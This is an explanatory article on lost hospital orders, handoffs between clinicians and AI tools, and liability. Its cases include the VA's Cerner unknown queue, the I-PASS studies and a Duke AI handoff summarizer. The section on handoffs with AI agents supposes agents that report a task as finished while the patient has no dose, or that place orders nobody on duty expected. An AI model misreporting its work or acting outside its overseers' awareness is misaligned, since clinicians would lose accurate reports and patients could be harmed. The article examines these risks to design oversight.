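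| Nobody acknowledges it | It is on the right list, but the day nurse leaves without opening it | A signed order |
| Someone enters it twice | A colleague thinks the first order failed and enters another, so the patient gets two doses | Her own signed order, and the other one if she looks |
| A cancellation goes astray | She cancels the dose after a new kidney test, but the nurse is already at the bedside with it | A cancelled order |
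| Nobody reads the result | The laboratory reports 3.3 at 23:40 while the night physician is busy on another ward | Nothing, until she opens the record |

*Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) examined 2,522 medication error reports from six US sites and linked 1,308 of them to the computerized ordering system. The most common faults included orders that never reached the intended location, wrong doses and duplicate orders. The system actively contributed to 171 of the errors, and a better one might have prevented the other 1,137. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* cites 889 medication error reports from Pennsylvania in the first half of 2016 that listed information technology as a factor. Missed doses were among the most common events in those reports.

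These counts depend on someone noticing and reporting an error, which is less likely when an order disappears, so lost orders are probably more common than reported. *The Unintended Consequences of Health Information Technology Revisited* (Coiera, Ash and Berg, 2016) noted that data on how often such failures happen were still limited, partly because many studies rely on incident reports.

When an order never arrives, nothing happens at its destination to alert staff, so someone has to be expecting something for the loss to be noticed. In the largest documented case of lost orders, patients were the ones expecting something.

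### The VA's unknown queue

*The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes how ordinary record software, not AI, lost orders. The software came from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to use it.

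A clinician who ordered a scan or an appointment had to pick a location from a drop-down list. Cerner was responsible for linking each kind of order to the locations that could handle it, but the list also showed unlinked locations. If the clinician picked one of those, the system accepted her signature and showed the order as successfully entered. It then sent the order to a list called the unknown queue, which hospital staff did not know about and could not open. Neither the clinician nor the clinic got a warning. In VA's old system, an invalid order triggered an alert, and the clinician could not sign it.

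Patients began asking about scans that nobody had scheduled, and on 28 October a radiology technician told Cerner about a lost order. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver over 11,000 orders. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other care, such as follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals.

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders from the queue and classified 149 adverse events as 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Two weeks after the missed date, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him. In a moderate case, a patient never got the compression stockings he needed and went to urgent care months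 later with badly swollen legs.

VA calls an event "minor" when it causes no injury, doesn't lengthen a hospital stay and doesn't require a higher level of care, so the label covers more than the word suggests. One minor case involved a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for a pharmacist appointment. By then, the patient had also been newly diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes. The delay may not have caused the kidney disease, but it removed a chance to prevent it.

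The 149 events come from VA's own review, which the inspectors did not independently verify. The events amount to about 12% of the orders reviewed, but that percentage may not hold for the nearly 10,000 other orders, most of which were for radiology.

### Who knew, and who had to fix it

Cerner knew about the queue. Customers had discussed problems with it on a company help forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner leader told inspectors that all of the company's clients had such a queue. Cerner's designated expert, a vice president, did not know of the company telling VA about the queue before the launch.

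According to a document Cerner later produced, a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told inspectors they had known nothing about it. VA's deputy secretary defended Cerner, citing minutes from the same month and a workshop in Kansas City at which VA staff had discussed the queue. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA information it could act on. Even if someone approved the queue in a meeting, the clinicians signing orders in Spokane didn't know it existed.

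VA staff told department leaders about the harm well before officials acknowledged it publicly. They described the major case to the deputy secretary in November 2021, and he forwarded their material to the executive director of the records program in December. In April 2022, the executive director told Congress that there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients.

Hospital staff did most of the repair work. A Cerner employee sent them a daily list of lost orders, and they had to cancel each one and enter it again. Reviewing the 1,286 orders took clinicians more than 450 hours, and a hospital leader estimated that staff needed another 597 hours to review them locally and act on them. Together, that comes to nearly 50 minutes per order. A senior leader in Spokane thought Cerner should monitor the queue itself, because its design was "a set up for clinician failure."

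Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021, eleven months after the technician's report. In February 2022, it added an alert for clinicians who tried to send an order to an unlinked location. VA staff could not list the queued orders themselves until March 2022.

### What the inspectors found when the work was "complete"

On 23 June 2022, the executive director told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning, the inspectors had run the report themselves and found 522 orders across six medical centers.

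Both numbers may have been accurate. VA wrote in its reply that 28 was the average for Mann-Grandstaff alone in May, and that the hospital had only five orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. The reassuring figure apparently came from the hospital where staff had been clearing the queue longest. Anyone told that a hospital system has fixed its lost orders should ask which sites the figure covers.

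VA disputed much of the report. It blamed human error for most unfilled orders and said the radiology orders should not count because they came from walk-in patients. The inspectors answered that radiology staff still had to deal with each of those orders. VA also argued that the queue was a safety net, and that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep it now that they knew how to use it. VA was right that a queue for undeliverable orders is a sensible safeguard, provided someone has the job of reading it, but in Spokane nobody had that job when the system went live.

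Two weeks after the report came out, Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that Oracle Cerner's leaders had confirmed that the software needed further updates. He also said the same system had been discontinuing future medication orders without notifying the prescriber or the pharmacist.

The inspectors had asked VA to evaluate the queue and the fixes, and to review how Cerner had failed to inform VA. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's online record, the office closed the recommendation on the fixes in February 2023 as implemented. It had already closed the one on Cerner as not implemented, and the inspectors never recorded a satisfactory answer to why nobody had told VA's clinicians about the queue.

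VA paused most launches of the system in April 2023 and planned to resume them at 13 sites in 2026, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). Complaints continue, and in November *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems.

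### Entering an order and communicating it

The clinicians in Spokane had entered their orders but had not communicated them to anyone. Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004) had warned about this difference long before. In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, they drew on their separate studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia to argue that hospital systems can cause errors by treating communication as only a transfer of information. When a physician types an order instead of telling a nurse about a patient's low potassium, the physician cannot see whether the nurse has understood, and the nurse cannot ask about the patient's kidneys.

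A year later, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, studied one such system in a teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed and shadowed staff, and identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. For example, doctors ignored reminders to renew antibiotics because the reminders went onto paper charts while the doctors were ordering on the computer. The system also scattered a patient's drugs over several screens, and its separate functions made double dosing easier.

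According to American Medical News (2005), critics quickly pointed out that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. AHRQ's *Patient Safety/Quality* also cautioned that the findings came from one hospital and one product. These objections limit the study's value as evidence of how often such errors happen elsewhere. They weaken its warning about communication less, since VA lost its orders in a much newer system 15 years later.

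Test results can be missed in the same way. VA's older record system alerts clinicians immediately to abnormal results, but *Improving outpatient safety through effective electronic communication* found that effective communication takes more than transferring the information. An alert puts the potassium result of 3.3 in the night physician's inbox. It doesn't show whether she has read it or decided on another dose.

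Falsely confirming that an order has been carried out can be worse than giving no confirmation. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*, by Donovan Smith and Butler, describes Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran in Ohio with advanced lung cancer who needed antibiotics in September 2022. When his wife called VA to ask where they were, a pharmacy employee told her they were in the overnight mail and gave her a tracking number, but it was for another veteran's package. Sands's antibiotics were waiting at a nearby VA pharmacy. He received antibiotics after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later.

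VA classified the delay as catastrophic, though nobody can know how long he would have lived without the delay. His wife had expected the drug and followed up on it, as a good nurse would, but she stopped because the information in the record system was wrong. Staff had already reported the tracking fault to Cerner more than once.

### The nurse who refused to give the fluids

Nurses also protect patients from harmful orders. A few years ago, Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Her blood pressure was dangerously low. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

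Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He objected, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard them changed the treatment.

Published accounts differ on what she got instead. Scientific American reports that the physician ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. *AI nurses*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, reports a slow infusion of intravenous fluids. She may have had both, but neither account mentions that. The hospital declined to discuss the case with Scientific American, and both accounts appear to rely on Hart. His story helps explain how a nurse's check works, but one case cannot show how often AI alerts mislead staff.

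Hart caught the problem because the protocol required a nurse to carry it out. He was at the bedside, where he could see the patient's catheter, and he could refuse to proceed. Refusing was also risky for him. The Independent reports that National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. A hospital that relies on nurses to question orders can't reasonably punish them for doing so.

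### When software carries out the step

A nurse still has to give a bag of fluid, but software can already book a scan, cancel an appointment or pass on an order. Scientific American also mentions systems that adjust a patient's oxygen with little human input. When software carries out one of these steps, nobody has to look at the patient first.

A hospital can build part of Hart's check into its software. A program could search the record for dialysis before it starts a sepsis protocol, and stop if it finds any. This would have worked for Hart's patient if her dialysis was in the record, but not if the catheter was the only sign of it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that AI models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

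Some steps can be automated with little loss. A clerk who forwards a blood test to the laboratory never sees the patient, so software can probably do that at least as well. Automation is more dangerous when the step required somebody to see the patient or talk to them by phone. Someone else must then look at the patient or ask the questions that person would have asked, and must be able to stop the software in time.

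None of this helps with an order that gets lost, because nobody sees it to object.

### How many orders a chain of steps loses

Suppose a hospital issues 400 orders a day and each order goes through six steps. The record system delivers it, a nurse acknowledges it, a department prepares what the nurse needs, someone carries it out, the outcome reaches the record, and a clinician reads it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. About 23 orders a day would fail at one or more steps.

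A daily check that finds 90% of these failures leaves about 2. The table shows what happens if the hospital changes the steps.

| Arrangement | Orders that fail out of 400 | Left after a check that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, each 99% reliable | 23.4 | 2.3 |
| Eight steps, each 99% reliable, because an AI agent adds two transfers | 30.9 | 3.1 |
| Six steps, one of which drops to 95% | 38.6 | 3.9 |
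| Six steps, each 99.9% reliable | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The daily check helps about as much as making every step ten times more reliable, and it is probably much cheaper. Staff in Spokane spent an estimated 165 hours monitoring and managing the queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, or a little over six hours a week. But even 2.3 orders a day add up to about 850 a year, so the reliability of each step still matters.

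The calculation is optimistic in assuming that failures are independent. Often they are not, because a single fault can affect every order of a certain kind. At VA, the missing links caused the loss of every order that a clinician sent to an unlinked location, day after day, rather than a random 1% of orders. A hospital can go for weeks with few losses and then lose hundreds of orders at once after a software update.

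Staff also have to compare the orders physicians signed with the orders that reached a department. If they check only the ward's list, they will find orders that nobody has acted on, but not those that never reached the list. If physicians signed 400 orders and only 390 reached a department, ten are missing, and staff can search for them without knowing where the software put them. The same comparison in Spokane would have exposed the queue on the first day.

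A daily check is also too slow for some orders, such as a dose of potassium due the same night, though it is usually soon enough to catch a routine scan that nobody booked.

### Closing the loop

Closed-loop tracking means following each order until there is evidence that someone has carried it out. It has four parts: an expected time for each step, an acknowledgement from whoever has to act, an alarm to a named person when the acknowledgement is late, and a list of all orders that are still open. For the two potassium orders, a hospital might set these limits:

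| Expected by | Step | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | A nurse acknowledges the drug order | She opens and accepts it in the record |
| 19:30 | She gives the dose | She records the dose at the bedside |
| 23:15 | A technician draws the blood | The laboratory logs the tube |
| 00:15 | The night physician acts on the result | She signs it and records whether to give more potassium |

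With these limits, the message that failed at 18:52 would have set off an alarm eight minutes later. The record system should start the clock when the physician signs the order, because if the agent that sends the message also runs the clock, one crash can stop both.

The acknowledgement must come from the person who will do the work. "Message delivered" shows only that one computer has reached another, and Sands's tracking number shows how misleading a status can be when it comes from an earlier step in the process. For the same reason, an order for a scan should stay open until a clinician has read the report. If it closes at booking, the list will show it as finished even if the patient never turns up.

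Tracking can cause duplicate orders if the hospital handles retries carelessly. An agent that gets no acknowledgement might send the potassium order again as a new one, and the nurse could find two valid orders and give both doses. Every retry should therefore carry the original order's number, so that the record system can accept only one dose against it. VA staff had to cancel each lost order before entering it again, which also prevents duplicates, but only if nobody forgets to cancel. A cancellation needs its own acknowledgement, because a nurse already holding the drug has to know not to give it.

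Too many alarms will make staff ignore them. If 23 orders a day are lost and another 40 are late, only about 37% of the alarms are for lost orders. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, yet policy required nurses to check every one. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its AI monitoring tools. A hospital can reduce the number of alarms by reserving immediate ones for urgent orders and leaving the rest to the daily list. Each alarm should show the patient, the order and the missing step so that the nurse doesn't have to look them up.

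VA eventually built part of such a system. Besides the alert and the queue report, it had sites name one person and two backups to check the queue every day. According to Cerner, the average number of orders in the queue at Mann-Grandstaff fell from 1,221 in December 2020 to 28 in May 2022. VA and Cerner made several changes in that period, so nobody can tell how much the daily check contributed. The 522 orders that inspectors found across six sites suggest that the check did not work equally well everywhere.

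An AI agent could be good at watching the list of open orders, since it can compare thousands every minute. But a hospital would need to record which orders the agent handled, so that staff who found one error could look for others like it. When the technician in Spokane reported one lost order, Cerner's staff could search for others and found 2,000 within a day. VA may find such a search harder with AI. The same inspector general found that VA had no process for identifying records that staff had created with AI chat tools, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

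The alarm for the potassium dose would go off at 19:00, as the day nurse is leaving. If it goes to his phone, he may see it only after he has left the ward, so the record system has to send it to whichever nurse is caring for the patient at that time.

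## Handing patients over when an AI tool holds part of the work

At 19:00 the record system may still list the day nurse for a patient even though he is leaving. Who should get the patient's alarm depends on what he and the night nurse have just said to each other.

A handoff passes a patient, or a task for a patient, from one person, team or system to another. A complete handoff transfers information, open tasks and the duty to act on them. For example, a day nurse tells the night nurse that a patient's potassium was 2.9 and that the patient has not had the potassium dose. She now has the information and knows the open task. If he adds, "I've just rung the pharmacy about it," she could reasonably think he will give the dose before he goes home, when he only meant to explain why it will reach her late. Each nurse then expects the other to give the dose, even though both know it is still due.

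Researchers usually define a handoff as passing on responsibility as well as information. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes it as a transfer of information and accountability, and *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* cites the World Health Organization in describing it as a transfer of "information and responsibility". Strictly, though, only ownership of the open task passes at 19:00, because the day nurse remains accountable.

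A malpractice case shows how the duty can get lost. *Malpractice Risks in Communication Failures* (2015), from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals and doctors, describes a 63-year-old man who saw his regular doctor about chest congestion and breathlessness. An X-ray showed pneumonia, but blood tests also raised concern about early heart failure. The doctor referred him to a lung specialist without mentioning the blood tests, assuming the specialist would look in the record. Nobody had asked the specialist to do anything about the heart, and he thought his job was to check the lungs. He found the patient much better and arranged no follow-up. Two days later the patient developed severe chest pain, and he died in intensive care.

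### What better handoffs changed

The best-studied way to improve handoffs is I-PASS, a routine named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last part, the person taking over repeats the main points back, which gives both people a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test of the I-PASS handoff program with junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted again during the same six months of the following year. The junior doctors had a two-hour workshop and practised in role play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses looked for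 errors in records, orders and incident reports. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 (no significant change) |
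| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (no significant change) |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. But medication errors, the largest category and the one closest to the potassium case, barely changed. This may be because nurses and pharmacists also handle drug orders, but the program trained only doctors.

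The study had no comparison group of hospitals, so other changes during those months could explain some of the improvement. The steady rate of harm without error is evidence against that, because sicker patients or less thorough record checks would probably have changed that rate too. But the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the training had taken place. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but error rates did not fall significantly at three of them, and at one of those three the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0. At another hospital it fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction is about 17% instead of 23%. The researchers introduced the whole program at once, so nobody can tell how much the repeating back contributed.

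Much the same team later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, half of which used it in adult internal medicine. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that harm from bad handoffs fell by 47%. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3. This time the researchers asked junior doctors how many of their patients a bad handoff had harmed, instead of searching patient records, and 58.6% replied. The doctors knew that their hospital had adopted I-PASS, and they may have reported less harm because they had spent months learning that the routine prevents it. In the community hospitals alone, the reduction was not statistically significant.

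Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and a separate team analyzed the data. In the handoffs the study observed, the receiving doctor summed up the plan well in 31% before the program and 83% afterwards.

Smaller studies mostly confirm that training improves handoffs, which is easier to show than a drop in injuries. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* found that every element of the handoff improved at a Sudanese teaching hospital. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or urinary infections. Those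 outcomes have many causes, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats as an open question whether experienced physicians keep using the routine. I-PASS probably prevents some harm, but nobody knows how much.

### What lawsuits and incident reports add

*Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (2022) examined a random sample of US claims from 2001 to 2011 in a CRICO database. Of these claims, 49% involved a communication failure, and 40% of those involved a failed handoff. Reviewers thought a handoff tool could have averted 77% of the claims with a failed handoff, or about 15% of all claims. Contingency plans (what to do if the patient's condition changes) were among the details most often miscommunicated.

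The lead researcher, Kate Humphrey, argues in *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* that the true benefit of better handoffs is probably larger, since few injuries lead to a claim. She may be right about the total number of injuries. But the 77% could easily be too high, because reviewers who know that a patient was harmed can easily imagine a conversation that would have prevented it. They also did not look at equally poor handoffs that led to no harm.

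CRICO's *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025) found communication failures in 40% of cases from 2014 to 2024, up from about 30% in 2009 to 2013. The share of these cases with failures between clinicians fell from 47% to 45%. But the 2015 report gave that share as 57% for the earlier period, so CRICO may have changed how it sorts cases, which makes the trend hard to trust. CRICO (2026) counts 11,742 cases with failures between clinicians and advises hospitals to assign follow-up tasks clearly and have the receiving clinician confirm them. In *Financial Impact of Medical Miscommunication*, Hannah Tremont of CRICO suggests that electronic records have made responsibility more diffuse as messages pile up in inboxes, which is plausible but cannot be tested with claims data.

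The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, collects reports of sentinel events, its term for the most serious incidents. Its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 1,575 of them. A missed potassium dose that killed the patient would probably count as a delay in treatment. The review lists 126 such delays, and the patient died in 76 of them.

Investigators named 1,565 contributing factors for the 126 delays. Unclear roles made up 4% of these factors, poor communication at handoffs 3%, and the lack of a formal accountability structure 3%. Each delay had about 12 factors on average, so a factor could contribute to many delays and still be a small share of the total. If investigators listed a factor no more than once per delay, unclear roles contributed to roughly half of the delays, and the other two each contributed to between 30 and 45%. Hospitals report voluntarily,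 so the Commission warns against drawing conclusions about how common such events are or whether they are increasing.

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* gives a much larger figure, attributing 80% of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs. CRICO's 2015 report credits the same number to a Joint Commission center, but as an estimate of how many serious errors involve miscommunication during handoffs. A bad handoff can be involved in an error without causing it. The weaker claim also fits better with the nine-hospital study, where handoffs improved a great deal but errors fell by only 23%.

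### When software writes the handoff note

At Duke University Hospital, 15 senior physicians take turns running an intensive care unit for heart and lung patients. They used to hand over patients by email or in conversation, often at the end of a long shift. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built an AI tool that summarizes the physicians' notes for each patient and sends the summary to the physician coming on duty.

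Two critical care physicians and two medical students checked 8,924 outputs, and DIHI reports that 98.4% passed a manual fact check. The test ran 97 cases four times each, producing 388 summaries, and each output was one of 23 measures scored for a summary. If the 98.4% covers all the outputs, about 143 failed. Those failures could have fallen in as few as 7 summaries or as many as 143, so between 2% and 37% of summaries would have contained an error. DIHI does not say which facts were wrong, and a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong admission date.

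DIHI calls the result exceptional, but it gives no error rate for the summaries that tired physicians used to write, which a hospital would want for comparison. It also does not report whether patients did better. The tool can only summarize what somebody wrote down. A physician who feels uneasy about a patient without recording it in the notes would probably mention it in conversation, but the software cannot find it. DIHI hopes physicians will write fuller notes once they know the tool relies on them.

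Even an accurate summary may not transfer the duty to act, because an emailed list of open orders does not show whether the incoming physician has agreed to deal with them. DIHI says physicians disliked receiving summaries through a Microsoft Teams channel, and it is looking for alternatives. In 2026 it funded two more projects, including a handoff tool for nurses.

Nurses elsewhere have criticized such notes. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that National Nurses United surveyed its members and "significant portions" of them disagreed with the content of AI-generated handoffs. He gives no percentages and does not say how many nurses answered or how the union chose them, so readers cannot tell from the survey how common the problem is. The union is also an interested party, since it wants legal limits on the number of patients per nurse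 and opposes using AI to address nursing shortages.

A nurse who disagrees with a note can be wrong, but she has usually just spent twelve hours with the patient. The hospital should want to know what she objected to, and she needs a way to correct the note before the next nurse reads it. The union does not reject AI altogether. Cathy Kennedy, one of its presidents, objects mainly to electronic records that replace conversations between nurses.

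### Four kinds of handoff with an agent

None of this research followed a task passing between a person and an AI agent. The I-PASS studies evaluated training for handovers between people, and DIHI checked the text of summaries but not what physicians did after reading them. The advice below is therefore based on analogy, and a hospital should test it on a ward before relying on it.

| Handoff | What the receiver must be told | How a failure would show |
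|---|---|---|
| Clinician to agent | The exact task, the deadline, and whom to call if it cannot be done | The agent reports the task as finished, but the patient has not had the dose |
| Agent to clinician | What is still open, what the agent has tried and stopped doing, and that the clinician must now act | Somebody opened the message, but nothing happened afterwards |
| Agent to agent | The order number, the deadline, the facts that limit what may change, and a person to return the task to | Both logs show success, but no blood sample reaches the laboratory |
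| Agent still working when the staff change | Which agents are active for the patient, on whose instructions, and how to stop them | Messages go to someone who has gone home, or an order appears that nobody on duty expected |

**From a clinician to an agent.** Suppose the day nurse, on his way out, tells the agent to "keep an eye on the potassium". A night nurse would ask him what to do if the pharmacy sends nothing. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as working in a loop. The agent takes a step, updates its running record of the task (its "context"), and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. If that condition is "reminder sent", the agent can stop at 19:05 while the drug is still in the pharmacy.

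The agent could repeat the task back in specific terms, as the receiver does in I-PASS. It might offer to remind the night nurse at 19:15, check for a recorded dose at 19:30 and, if there is none, alert the charge nurse, who runs the ward for that shift. The day nurse could then see whether this is what he meant. He would still need to hand the order to a person, because an agent cannot be its owner.

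**From an agent to a clinician.** An agent escalates when it reaches the limit of what it may do or cannot finish a task. The message has to go to whoever is on duty, which after 19:00 is probably not the day physician named on the order. The agent also has to stop working on the task or state clearly which actions it is continuing. Otherwise, the night nurse may fetch the potassium herself while the agent has a second dose sent up.

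Agents can also escalate too often, as physicians found in Utah's prescription pilot. Staff may then learn to ignore needless messages, as they do false alarms.

**From one agent to another.** The agent that handled the potassium order might pass the 23:00 blood test to another agent that plans the laboratory's rounds. The second agent has only what the first one sends and whatever it can look up. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent may update its context by summarizing what happened earlier. The summary could leave out the patient's weak kidneys, which might seem irrelevant to drawing blood. If 23:00 is busy, the planning agent could then move the test to 06:00. That would be fine for many patients, but this one would go unchecked overnight after a dose of potassium.

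When two nurses make such a change at the desk, a colleague may overhear and object, which can't happen when two programs make it. The first agent should therefore send the reason for the time along with the time, and any later change should go back to a clinician for approval.

Suppose an AI agent keeps working through a shift change. The day physician has told it to prepare a second dose of potassium if the 23:00 test is still low. At 23:40 the result comes back low, at 3.3, and the agent puts an order in her queue while she is asleep at home. If the order goes to the night physician instead, she may not know why it is there. She may also have already ordered potassium herself, in which case signing the agent's order would give the patient too much.

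The day physician should therefore mention the agent at 19:00, as she would mention a specialist who had promised to see the patient later. The night physician also needs to know how to stop it. Zhao and colleagues treat human approval and interruption as limits that an agent cannot bypass, but these limits are of little use to a physician who does not know the agent is working.

Shift change also makes people go through their unfinished work. A nurse reading out his list at 19:00 sometimes comes across a task he had forgotten. An agent doesn't work in shifts, so its work gets no such review unless the hospital schedules one. At each shift change, the agent could list its open tasks for every patient, and the incoming nurse or physician could accept or refuse each one.

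### An escalation message for the potassium order

I-PASS can be adapted to messages from an agent, with some changes to its structure. A physician can ask a colleague questions and judge from her voice how worried she is, but an agent's message has to include how urgent the case is and what information is missing.

| I-PASS part | Between two physicians | In a message from an agent |
|---|---|---|
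| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How soon somebody must act, and why |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital and how the stay has gone | The few facts that bear on this order, with their times |
| Action list | What remains to be done | What remains to be done, and what the agent has already tried |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might change, and what to do then | Instructions from the physician or hospital policy, and anything the agent could not check |
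| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the plan | The receiver enters what she will do and when, or refuses |

In the potassium case, the agent's message at 18:52 failed, and by 19:00 no nurse had acknowledged the order. The next message could read:

> **To the night nurse, bed 12. Sent 19:01. Please reply by 19:06.**
>
> **Urgency:** Give potassium by 19:30. The level was 2.9 at 18:40, low enough to upset the heart rhythm.
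>
> **Patient:** The patient has weak kidneys (last tested today at 07:10), so too much potassium is also dangerous.
>
> **To do:** Give one small dose by mouth. The day physician signed the order at 18:50, and the pharmacy has released it. The record shows no dose given. A repeat blood test is due at 23:00.
>
> **Already tried:** The agent messaged the day nurse once, at 18:52, but he did not acknowledge it. The agent has not requested another dose.
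>
> **If there is a problem:** If the patient cannot swallow or the dose looks wrong, do not give it. Call the night physician on 4417.
>
> **Not checked:** Whether anyone gave potassium without recording it, and whether the current drip contains any.
>
> **Your reply:** Enter what you will do and by what time, or choose "I cannot take this". If you do not reply by 19:06, this goes to the charge nurse.

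The line about unchecked facts may be the most useful, because a neat message can make it look as if somebody has already checked everything. At 19:01 the day nurse may still be on the ward, so the night nurse can ask him whether he gave the patient anything. The line about problems should come from the physician or from hospital-approved rules, because an agent that made up its own clinical advice would be doing more than passing on an order.

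The night nurse has to type her reply because words such as "giving it by 19:20" commit her to a particular act, whereas tapping "OK" would show only that she had opened the message. But typing is a nuisance at the busiest time of the evening, so the hospital should require it only for urgent orders and accept a single tap for the rest.

Until the night nurse replies, a person must still be responsible for the order. The hospital could make the charge nurse responsible for every order awaiting handover between shifts. If the night nurse is dealing with an emergency at another bed, she can refuse the order, and the charge nurse will know by 19:02 that somebody else has to give the potassium. The record will also show who accepted the order and when, which will matter if the patient comes to harm overnight.

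## Deciding who answers when an order causes harm

If the patient is harmed overnight, his family will want an explanation and may want compensation. Who owes them these depends on what went wrong, as two versions of the potassium case show.

In the first version (the wrong order), the agent fails to find the kidney tests and drafts the usual dose. The day physician signs it, the pharmacist releases it and the night nurse gives it. At 02:00 the patient's heart stops because his potassium is too high. In the second version (the missing order), the physician signs the right dose, but the agent's message fails and nobody gives the drug. At 02:00 the patient's heart stops because his potassium is too low. In both versions, the hospital's emergency team revives him, but he has lasting brain damage.

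In the United States, the family could sue the clinicians, the hospital or the developer. Some reformers would also make the AI tool itself answerable by letting it hold a licence to practise. A court can hold several parties liable for the same injury, and an employer or licensing board can discipline a clinician whatever the court decides. Most of this law is state law, so details vary by state.

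### The clinician who signed

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and injured them as a result. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what such a colleague would have done. If a reasonably competent physician would also have signed the order, the day physician is not liable for it, even if it harmed the patient.

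A physician who orders the wrong dose without checking the patient's kidney tests is likely to be held liable, because a careful physician would have checked them. It would not help her much that software drafted the dose, or that she was following its unusual advice. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a 2026 article on AI that monitors hospital infections, warns that clinicians risk liability if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care and a patient is injured. It adds that this risk encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

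Professional bodies mostly want clinicians to stay in charge. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians, not decide by itself, and that physicians should oversee any use of it in patient care. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) holds that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a technology fails.

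A standing AMA policy, H-480.939, would place liability on whoever is best positioned to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Developers of autonomous clinical systems would have to accept liability for their systems' errors. An organization would be liable if it forced clinicians to use a tool in a way that prevented them from reducing the risk.

The argument for holding the clinician liable is that somebody has to be in charge of a patient, and that person must judge advice from every source. A physician who acts on a colleague's bad suggestion has still made the decision, and this view treats a program as one more adviser. She also has a licence and an insurer, and she can examine the patient, which the developer cannot. The rule is practical for patients too, since a family can find out her name and sue her without hiring anyone to analyse the software.

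### Liability sinks

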